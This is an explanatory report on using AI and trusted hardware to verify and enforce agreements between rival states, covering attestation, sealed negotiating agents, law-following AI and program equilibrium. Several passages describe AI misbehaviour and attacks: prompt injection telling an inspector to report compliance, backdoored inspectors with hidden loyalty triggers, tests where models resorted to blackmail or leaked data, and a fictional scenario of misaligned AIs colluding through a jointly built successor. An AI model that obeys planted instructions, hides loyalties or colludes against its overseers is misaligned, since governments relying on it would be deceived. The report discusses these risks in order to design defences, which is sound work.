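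### How an inspection would work

Suppose the United States and China each want to check that the other is complying with the cap on training runs described earlier. They first agree on the questions, the model that will answer them, and the form of the answers.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this step with two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing what they own. They choose a model and a prompt, and agree that each person will enter one number and the model can reply only "first" or "second". In another example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customer data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database, but can answer only "yes" or "no".

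For the cap, the governments might ask the model whether any training run at a site used more than 10 million chip-hours. They could allow a third answer, "the records are incomplete", so that the model doesn't have to guess. They also need to limit the number of questions, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one location from about a million (2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576).

The operators then load the model into sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a computer where even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter a running program. Baker and colleagues point out that both sides can examine the program's code in advance.

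They still need to know that the machine is running the program they examined. Attestation provides cryptographic evidence of this, in a process that Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, set out:

1. The government that wants to check the machine sends it a new random number.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
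3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that only genuine hardware of that kind holds.
4. The government checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it examined. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a recording of an old one.

The inspected government waits until then to send its encrypted records. The program reads them, a filter blocks everything except the permitted answers, and both governments receive the result. The program then deletes the records and its working notes. Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the program's judgement was good or the records were true.

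Developers have already built parts of this system. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in sealed hardware and produced results that outsiders could verify. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software. Duddu and He's prototype answers questions about private documents. In one of their examples, two banks could learn which kinds of suspicious account they both have without showing each other their lists.

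Purely mathematical methods could in principle protect the data without trusted hardware, but running a language model this way can take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word), according to Duddu and He.

### The inventor's dilemma

Inventors face the same problem as the country with the vulnerable base. A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once the buyer has seen it, the inventor can't take it back. Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are meant to solve this problem but are expensive to enforce. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the problem as a game between an inventor and an investor.

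Suppose an invention is worth *ω* with the investor's help, and the inventor could get only a fraction of that, *α*<sub>0</sub>*ω*, by working alone. The investor can take whatever the inventor reveals without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing and keeps *α*<sub>0</sub>*ω*, while the investor gets nothing.

Now suppose the inventor and the investor each delegate the negotiation to an AI agent in sealed hardware. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes everything. The inventor can safely reveal the whole invention because the investor can't get it without paying. In the model, the agents split the gain from the deal equally, so the inventor's share of the total is (1 + *α*<sub>0</sub>)/2.

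If the invention is worth 100 and *α*<sub>0</sub> is 0.4, then without the sealed hardware the inventor gets 40 and the investor gets nothing. The deal adds 60, which they split equally, so the inventor ends up with 70 and the investor with 30.

The country with a secret military technology, in Clifton's earlier example, is in the inventor's position.

The result depends on the security of the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the key to the secret among several hardware providers, so that thieves would need the help of a minimum number of them. Suppose five providers would have to collude and would split the value of the secret equally, and each has a 50% chance of keeping its share and a 50% chance of losing it and paying a penalty of 30. If the secret is worth 100, each provider expects 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so stealing isn't profitable. In this example, stealing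 becomes profitable when the secret is worth more than 150, and at 200 each provider expects to gain 5.

An inventor whose secret is worth more than the limit can reveal just part of it, if the secret can be divided. Suppose the limit is 60 and the invention is worth 100. The inventor sells the part worth 60 for 42 and keeps the rest, which is worth 16 to the inventor alone. The inventor gets 58 in total and the investor gets 18, so both still do better than they would without a deal.

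The penalty is the weakest part of this argument when the secrets are military. A court can fine a company that steals a trade secret, but a government that ordered its own chip companies to steal a rival's plans could protect them from punishment. The secret might also be worth more to that government than any plausible fine.

The agents can also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues limit the damage by capping what the investor's agent can pay and setting a minimum that the inventor's agent will accept. In one calculation, where the most valuable possible invention is worth 1, the investor gains on average despite payment errors of up to 0.6 with the cap, or 0.4 without it. But the model assumes that errors don't grow with the invention's complexity, and agents may misjudge complex secrets most.

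Stephenson and colleagues give two reasons why a cryptographic proof of one fact might not be enough, even if it seems simpler than showing an agent the whole secret. First, a buyer who learns only that a product can lift 10,000 pounds might expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Second, the fact itself may be valuable. During the Second World War, news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. An AI inspector can reduce the first problem by reading everything before it answers, but it can't prevent the second if the agreed answer is itself a useful secret.

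### Forgetting as a commitment

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) extends this reasoning to other situations where a party could benefit from a reliable way to forget. It adds an imaginary pill to standard games. A player who takes the pill loses chosen memories, and the other players can see that it was taken. Humans have no such pill, but an AI agent in sealed hardware could forget in nearly the same way.

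In one example, two countries, A and B, send generals to inspect each other's forces. The generals negotiate a settlement based on who would win a war, and then forget what they saw, so neither country can use it to plan an attack. Their governments would still learn something from the settlement. If A's general settles for 50 after demanding 80, A can infer that B is strong.

Forgetting can even benefit the party that forgets. Suppose a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and the most the customer would pay each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers whether the customer bought on the first day, it will charge more on the second to one who did. Some customers therefore turn down a first-day price they would otherwise accept, and the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If it forgets, it charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5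 in total. A government may likewise hide less from this year's inspector if it knows that nobody can use the answers against it next year.

But a party could also use forgetting to get its way. In another example, a buyer and a carpet seller each wait for the other to give in. If only the buyer can take the pill, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer keeps forgetting how long they have been haggling and never raises the offer, so the seller gives in. A delegate that visibly erased its memory of a negotiation might likewise make a rival give in. All these results are theoretical, and Schlegel and Sun didn't test them on people or AI systems.

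### Disclosure on conditions

Di Giovanni and Clifton ask what parties could achieve if they could make both their disclosures and their actions depend on each other's commitments. In their model, each party submits a device that decides whether to reveal its private information and what to do next. The device might work like this:

- If every other party has submitted the agreed device, reveal the information and carry out the agreement.
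- If one party has submitted something else, reveal nothing to that party and punish it.

They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. This is the basis for the result Clifton cited, that an efficient outcome (one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) is always available. Verifiable disclosure removes the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite found for mediators.

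A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, since two governments are unlikely to write identical code. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that checks how the other programs behave. Programs that simulate each other could get stuck in an endless loop, so each has a small chance of cooperating without checking. This ends the loop but occasionally lets a cheater take advantage.

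A program must also let others read its strategy without letting them read its secrets. Clifton's idea of having copies of AI agents inspect one another could achieve this if the copies were in a secure box. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that the agents' devices hadn't agreed to disclose.

Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires. The theorem also doesn't solve the problem of clashing demands, because it leaves many efficient outcomes to choose from.

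### Do AI agents act on the evidence?

If an inventor's secret is safe in sealed hardware, the inventor's agent should reveal it in full. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this. They had ten models play an inventor's agent replying to an investor's agent. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and 4, Kimi K2.5, and MiniMax M2.5.

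Each model received ten inventions under four conditions, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure score |
|---|---|
| The prompt said it was not in sealed hardware | 0.303 |
| The prompt said it was in sealed hardware | 0.445 |
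| The prompt said so, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| The prompt said so, but an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim in the prompt raised the average score by 0.142, while a successful attestation check added only 0.023. The effect of a successful check varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. Three models revealed less after the check passed, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score fell from 0.569 to 0.163. A failed check made all ten models more cautious, with reductions ranging from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4.

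The models therefore responded sensibly to a warning but not to good evidence of safety. Bottazzi and Park used invented attestation results and did not run the agents in real sealed hardware, which they explain would have hidden the replies they needed to score. They also treat disclosure as a sign that a model recognises a secure environment, although a model might stay cautious for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the ten subjects.

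They started this work after a trial with the strategy game Diplomacy. They had expected sealed negotiations to help AI players form alliances, but the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances.

A model can't examine the computer it runs on, so a dishonest host could tell it that the attestation check had passed. The government using the agent should instead check the attestation with ordinary software before sending any secrets. The government would still have to train the agent to share the secrets when the check succeeds. This is mainly a problem for delegates, which choose what to reveal, because an inspector's permitted answers are fixed in advance.

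### What can go wrong

Sealed hardware can leak. An attacker might learn secrets from how long a computation takes or how much power it uses, especially with physical access to the machine. Duddu and He exclude such leaks from their security claims. Shumailov and colleagues noted in early 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips couldn't keep data confidential in their own memory, so operators had to isolate the machines and restart them between jobs. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing hardware was secure enough for international inspections.

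Some break-ins leave traces in the machine's logs. To detect others, the inspected government could give the inspector a few harmless details that appear nowhere else in the government's files. If its rival later acts on one of them, the inspection has probably leaked.

Answers can also reveal more than the parties agreed. A model might copy a sentence from a secret document or paraphrase it. Duddu and He trained their model to resist copying, and added a monitor that rewrites answers when it detects a paraphrased secret. They report negligible leakage, even against attackers who knew about the defences, and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. Governments could be stricter by allowing only preset answers, released at fixed times so that delays can't be used to send a message. Before a real inspection, they could test whether anyone can recover invented secrets from the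 inspector's answers.

A perfectly secure inspector can still give a wrong answer if records are forged or missing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that makes a hash, or fingerprint, of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the original data. Months later, the inspectors can pick fingerprints at random and ask the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. Altered data won't match its fingerprint, and the operator would have to explain any missing data. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The method can't detect work at an undeclared data centre.

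The inspected government could also use prompt injection, such as a hidden sentence telling the inspector to report that the site is compliant. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, cite a 2025 case in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. A strict limit on answers would help stop such a leak, but it wouldn't stop a false report of compliance. Attestation wouldn't either, because the inspector would be running the correct program on a misleading document. Testers could hide a known violation among similar documents to see whether the inspector finds it. They could also remove passages irrelevant to the question. If the answer changes, someone may have planted instructions in those passages.

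An inspector with a hidden loyalty would be harder to expose. Its developer might have trained it to behave normally until it sees a particular name or phrase, and then to favour one side. Attestation would not detect this, because it confirms only that nobody has changed the model. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for such backdoors. Swapping the countries' names in test cases might reveal a crude bias, but testers could easily miss a rare trigger.

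Even an honest inspector may not be good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to check solutions to a simple puzzle about colouring the points of a graph. It recognised only 14% of the correct solutions. It more often wrote a correct program for checking them, which suggests using ordinary programs for exact tasks, such as adding up chip-hours, and keeping the model for documents that require interpretation.

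### Whose model, and whose chips?

Rival governments have reason to distrust any inspector the other side supplies. Attestation requires trusting the hardware's manufacturer, because anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could make a fake machine look genuine. Duddu and He assume that all parties trust a manufacturer such as Intel or Nvidia. China might suspect that the US government could force an American company to help it cheat, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

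The two governments could build the hardware together, with engineers from both countries watching each stage. But Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique could adequately protect a chip against a highly capable adversary during design and manufacture. A software update cannot repair sabotage from those stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments may be able to take the authority to approve a chip's software from the manufacturer and give it to a verifier they choose. That would help if they distrusted the manufacturer's software, but not if someone had altered the chip itself.

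Cankaya and colleagues' device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own components and watches what the other's components send. For example, an optical splitter gives the inspected government a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only fingerprints. Some network traffic contains random numbers, which could hide messages. The device replaces these with numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither can choose them.

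Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months to build, but they have published only a design. The device also solves only the easier part of the problem, because the governments still need a secure place to read the original records, whether to compare them with a fingerprint or to ask a model what they mean.

An open model, whose internal parameters anyone can examine, would let both sides confirm that they are using the same inspector. Shumailov and colleagues argue that full attestation in sealed hardware practically requires open models and open code. However, the inspected government could test thousands of versions of its records on its own copy of the model and submit the one that best fools the inspector. The governments could make this harder by choosing at random from several approved models after the records are submitted.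 Even with an open model, experts cannot reliably find a hidden loyalty by looking at its billions of parameters.

They could also use two inspectors, one from each side. Suppose that each misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations missed | Compliant sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either inspector reports a violation | 4% | 9.75% |
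| Both inspectors report a violation | 36% | 0.25% |

Neither rule works if an inspector is disloyal. Under the first, a government's inspector could accuse the rival government without evidence, and under the second, it could protect its own side by never reporting a violation. The governments could instead investigate when the inspectors disagree, starting with the records that led to the different answers. Like forecasters' errors, the inspectors' errors may be correlated, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than the table suggests.

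Using two inspectors also means each government lets its rival's model read its secrets. The limits on answers therefore have to work even if the model tries to leak secrets. A small program that permits only "yes", "no" or "the records are incomplete" is much easier for both sides to check than a language model. Each government could run its own copy of this filter and require every answer to pass through both. If one side blocked an answer, the other would see that it was missing and could ask for an explanation.

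This arrangement suits questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a training run exceeded the cap. It offers less protection when the inspector has to write a report, because any sentence could contain a hidden message. The governments could start with records that would do little harm if they leaked, such as old logs of chip use, and keep model parameters and military plans out of the system until both sides had tried and failed to break it.

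## Making promises binding

Monitoring can show a party that its rival has broken an agreement, but the party must also be able to enforce the agreement. In the earlier example of shifting power, A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Suppose B then breaks its promise to hand over 50, and A detects this at once. Fighting would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to A, so A does nothing. Adding a fine to the agreement doesn't help, because A would have to fight to collect it.

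*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents that uphold treaties, applies this worry to sharing the benefits of AI. A leading country might promise others part of its future wealth in return for their restraint, then break the promise once the country is too strong for them to punish. A remedy therefore has to take effect before power shifts, and AI might help with four kinds.

| Remedy | What holds the stronger party to its promise | Main weakness |
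|---|---|---|
| Automatic penalties | It has already paid a deposit, which a program releases after a breach | It may grow strong enough to seize the deposit or do without it |
| AI arbitration | Both sides accepted the arbitrator in advance, and a program carries out the rulings | The arbitrator can err, and its rulings need something to enforce them |
| Agents that obey the agreement | Its own AI agents refuse to break it | It may secretly use other agents |
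| A jointly built successor | A system that neither side controls carries out the treaty | Neither side can easily correct the system |

### Deposits and arbitrators

The two developers each get 60 if both slow down and 30 if both race. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 10. Suppose each first deposits 25 with a third party. If a developer races, the third party gives its deposit to the other. Racing alone now yields 80 − 25 = 55, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. If its rival races, a developer gets 10 + 25 = 35 by slowing down, more than the 30 it would get by racing too. Each developer therefore does better to slow down, whatever the other does.

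If racing alone were worth 200, the deposit would have to exceed 140. A developer that expects most of its wealth to come from future AI may not have that much now.

An ordinary program can release the money, and AI would help decide whether a breach has happened. But with the 2% false alarm rate used earlier and monthly checks, a compliant developer would have a 70% chance of losing its deposit within five years, if the errors were independent. An AI arbitrator could consider the developer's explanation before the program releases the money, and could interpret terms that the drafters left vague.

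*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches in a board game between two copies of the same language model. Players paid coloured chips to cross coloured squares, and each lacked one of the colours, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but could break those promises.

The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts. In one version, a judge model turned the deal into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player who didn't have the chips it owed scored zero. In another, the judge reread the whole negotiation at each move and decided whether the deal covered that move. Contracts could improve the players' joint results more than ordinary trading did. The models did poorly on boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help,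 which is the situation most like a shift in power.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation. It tested six model set-ups on four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. Scores range from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
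| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that acts for everyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, all three mechanisms scored at least 0.99. But the game itself enforced the contracts, so the experiment shows how models use binding contracts but not how rivals could make contracts binding. Repeated play needs no enforcer, but it works because each player can punish the other later, and a party that expects to become much stronger has less reason to fear later punishment.

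### Agents that refuse to cheat

Cullen O'Keefe, who proposed law-following AI, gives the example of two leading developers, X and Y. They are considering a deal to split the profits from AGI and adopt the same minimum safety measures, so that neither has to race. X worries that Y will build an agent whose only goal is to enrich Y's shareholders. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. If the agents earned 100 and only 20 went through Y's accounts, X's half would be worth 10 instead of 50. Y's agent might also corrupt the legal process that X would rely on. X can foresee this, so it probably won't sign.

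Y's agent is perfectly obedient in this example. Its intent alignment makes Y's promise less credible, because Y has a capable agent that would help break it. To solve this, O'Keefe proposes that both companies use law-following agents, which refuse to break the law even when doing so would benefit their operator. He proposes six clauses.

| Clause | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Every sufficiently advanced agent that a party trains, uses, benefits from or deploys must follow the law | Y earning hidden profits through an agent that it doesn't officially run |
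| A neutral third party, sworn to confidentiality, may inspect the agents and their development | Y falsely claiming that its agents follow the law, or X using inspections to steal secrets |
| The parties instruct these agents to assume that the agreement binds them too | An agent reasoning that only the company has signed |
| The parties generally make all their agents give full effect to the agreement | Y complying through some agents while others undermine the deal |
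| Neither party may use AI to its advantage in a legal dispute unless the other has free and equal access to it | Y winning a bad case with a superhuman AI lawyer |
| Ambiguous terms mean whatever restricts the agents and their operators more | An agent searching the contract for loopholes |

O'Keefe accepts that such an agreement would probably not be watertight. It also relies on courts, which companies have but rival states mostly lack.

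O'Keefe and colleagues later based the idea on the law of agency, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains. A human agent who breaks the law for an employer remains accountable, which limits what the employer can gain by delegating. The group wants AI agents to have a similar duty to obey the law. Law-following AI has since become a research field and a policy proposal that would require such designs in certain settings. More than forty scholars attended the field's first workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

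Existing law may be too weak a standard for AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale, so laws written for people may not forbid them. An agent might also follow a law's wording while defeating its purpose. One suggestion is to design agents that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, instead of obeying it only to avoid penalties.

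*Treaty-Following AI* extends the proposal to states. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's orders unless they breached a named treaty. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press, or fear prosecution. A loyal agent without legal limits would have little reason to do the same. It might also break the treaty without orders because it judged that its government would benefit. Other countries couldn't tell whether the government had approved, so a government that meant to comply would struggle to prove it.

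Treaty-following agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, since each agent would keep its own actions within the treaty. But a government's rivals would still have to check that its agents really followed the treaty, and that it wasn't giving forbidden tasks to other agents or to people. Developers also can't yet guarantee that agents will obey. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct orders not to.

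### A successor that carries out the treaty

Clifton describes a more radical commitment called a value handshake, in which two AGIs build a successor whose goal is to act according to their treaty. Two governments could similarly commission a joint system to allocate computing power and distribute the profits. The stronger government could ignore a system that only gave advice, so to bind it, the system would need control over something valuable, such as the data centres.

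There may not be time to make promises binding by building more transparent successors. Clifton notes that building one could be slow and difficult, and a party that diverted effort to it might fall behind its rival. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they could design a successor that both sides trusted.

### Programs that read each other

AI agents could also bind themselves without an outside enforcer if each could read the other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting, and neither can do better by submitting a different one.

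Suppose the two developers submit programs that decide whether to slow down or race. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a simple example called CliqueBot. It cooperates (slows down) if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects (races) otherwise. If both developers submit CliqueBot, both slow down and get 60. A developer that switches to any other program makes its rival's CliqueBot race, so it can get at most 30, rather than the 80 it would get by racing while its rival slowed down.

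DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. The other program doesn't have to be an exact copy of DupocBot.

Two DupocBots can cooperate even though each needs proof that the other will, which seems circular. This is possible because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It implies that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Here, *P* is the statement "both programs cooperate".

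1. If a short enough proof of *P* exists, both programs will find it.
2. Each program cooperates when it finds the proof, so *P* is true.
3. The formal system can prove steps 1 and 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*.
4. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

This simple form of the theorem ignores the limit on the proof's length, but Critch and colleagues showed that the argument still works if the limit is large enough. DupocBot also cannot be exploited, because no valid proof can show that a defecting program will cooperate.

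Ordinary programs are much harder to analyse. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and each program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

### What language models make of each other's strategies

Language models can judge a program without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% after the researchers scrambled nearly all the meaningful names in the code. But these programs came from a public library, and a rival government could write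 one to mislead the model.

The model Kimi K2 then wrote programs and revised them after seeing its opponent's code. Some agents were told to cooperate honestly, some to deceive where useful, and some only to maximise their score. In a simulation where successful types spread, both the honest and the deceptive populations were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the score-maximisers displaced both. Readable code therefore made honest cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it.

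Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player reads the other's strategy, then either shares a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 applied nine strategies to one another, and those that shared only with suitable partners did best. One of them, Mirror, shares only with players who would share with it. When Mirror meets Mirror, the instructions allow both to share or both to refuse, and Claude chose sharing.

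Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can recognise the same strategy in different words, but it can also misread one. In Glass's example, where the sum is 60, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. A cooperative player therefore loses a lot if others mistake it for a selfish one. States would have a similar reason to write their commitments plainly.

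### Is that the code that runs?

In all these experiments, the researchers ran the games themselves, so the players could trust that the strategies they read were the ones in use. Nobody has worked out how to give rival states the same assurance. Attestation can show that a particular program is running on a particular machine, but not that the program controls what a government does. China could show the United States a program that chooses to slow AI development while racing ahead in a hidden data centre, and the United States could do the same.

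Even the right code may not reveal enough if the agent is a language model, because experts can't reliably interpret its parameters. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code written by language models could meet the standards of a formal proof.

Partial knowledge of an opponent may still help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight fixed programs that received only limited information about their opponents. More information allowed more cooperation and made cooperation more likely to spread, with a few exceptions at low levels of transparency. None of the programs was a language model, and the researchers chose which eight to include.

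### Threats and races to commit

The same tools can make threats binding. Suppose A threatens to sabotage B's data centres unless B pays 30. The sabotage would cost B 50 and A 20. B could normally ignore the threat, because A would lose 20 and gain nothing by carrying it out. But if A has built an AI system that will carry it out whenever B refuses, B does better to pay 30 than to lose 50.

B could protect itself by building a system that never pays. Let *r* be the probability that B has done so without A knowing. A's expected gain from making the threat is then 30(1 − *r*) − 20*r* = 30 − 50*r*, which is positive whenever *r* is below 0.6. A might therefore make the threat even if it thought there was a 50% chance of having to carry it out.

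Each side also has a reason to commit first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

Conditional commitments might keep two AIs from being bound to incompatible demands, since each could promise to drop its demand if it conflicted with the other's. But an AI that makes this promise gives the other a reason to demand more and wait for it to give way, so each may prefer to make an unconditional demand.

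### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties keep their original demands but reduce the damage if those demands clash, so they don't have to agree on a fair split.

A renegotiation program does this by adding a fallback. Suppose A still insists on at least 70 and B still refuses to give more than 50. If both programs contain the same fallback, A and B hold the binding lottery described earlier instead of fighting, so A's expected payoff rises from 40 to 60 and B's from 20 to 40. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI would set off a doomsday device if talks failed, and the fallback is for both AIs to attempt a takeover without the device.

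A surrogate goal reduces the damage from threats. B could design its AI to treat a threat to do something harmless as seriously as a threat of sabotage. Clifton gives the example of simulating clouds. A would be just as likely to get its 30 by threatening to simulate clouds, and would lose less if it had to carry out the threat. If B refused to pay, A would simulate clouds instead of sabotaging B's data centres.

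But making conflict less damaging can encourage larger or firmer demands. Without the lottery, A should hold out for 70 only if it thinks the chance that B will yield is above one in three. With the lottery, A gets at least 60 by holding out and only 50 by accepting B's terms, so it always holds out. If B had expected A to accept 50, agreeing to the lottery would reduce B's expected payoff from 50 to 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join such schemes only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and it regards the exact conditions as an open question.

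Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule these out by mistake. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, but this would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to approve the change. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, so negotiators can't yet leave the problem to them.

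### Agreements that nobody can undo

A binding agreement can stay in force after its terms stop serving their purpose. If a treaty sets a fixed cap on training compute, for example, developers will be able to train more capable models under that cap as methods improve. An AI system bound to the original number would eventually permit models that the treaty was meant to prevent.

The governments could let the system accept amendments that both approve, but whichever side benefited from the outdated cap might refuse. If either government could leave on its own, a rising power would do so once it was strong enough, and the original commitment problem would return. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad treaty, though each side would start preparing for the day it ended.

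The most serious mistake would be to bind two countries to a deal that serves their AI systems rather than the countries. Both endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, include such a deal. In the "race" ending, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. They negotiate a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them, and the public celebrates. The successor secretly answers to the two AIs, which have divided the world between themselves. In the "slowdown" ending, only the American AI is aligned, and the Chinese AI betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space.

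The scenario shows how a treaty could look like a diplomatic success while the negotiators' real agreement stayed hidden. It isn't evidence that this will happen, and neither ending assumes intent alignment on both sides. Duclaux and colleagues point to a real case of AI agents cooperating in the Hugging Face incident, where some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between programs in their experiments as a model of collusion, so their finding about transparency is also a warning. They suggest controlling how much AI agents can learn about one another. This conflicts with program equilibrium, where agents can trust each other only because they can read each other's code. One compromise would be for each government's inspectors to read both agents' code and tell the agents only whether it passed inspection.

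## Strengthening defences against those who do not comply

An agreement between the United States and China doesn't restrain a criminal gang, a third country, or a government that has decided to cheat. Strong defences limit what any of them can gain, so the agreement can survive some cheating.

In the monitoring example, a government gained 10 from undetected cheating and lost 30 if caught, so the detection rate had to exceed 25% to deter cheating. If better defences halve the gain to 5, the rate has to exceed only 5/35, or about 14%.

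Defences can also make more deals possible. In the original bargaining example, A would win a prize of 100 with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 20. If stronger defences raise that cost to 35, fighting is worth 60 − 35 = 25 to A and 40 − 35 = 5 to B. Both now prefer any split that gives A between 25 and 95 to fighting, so the bargaining range is 70 wide instead of 40.

Some defences make the defender safer but give it less reason to settle, because they reduce its losses in a war. If B's backups and shelters cut its losses from 20 to 10 while A's stay at 20, the range of settlements that both prefer to war narrows from 40 to 30.

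### Finding and fixing software flaws

To defend software, someone has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and get users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers had similar models. After a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more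 organisations to join, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

These results are claims by Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can't check most of them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the details, and he rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Outsiders can follow this work more closely on Anthropic's public dashboard, which gives these totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

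| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total. Their count also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without this review, some because they had asked for everything.

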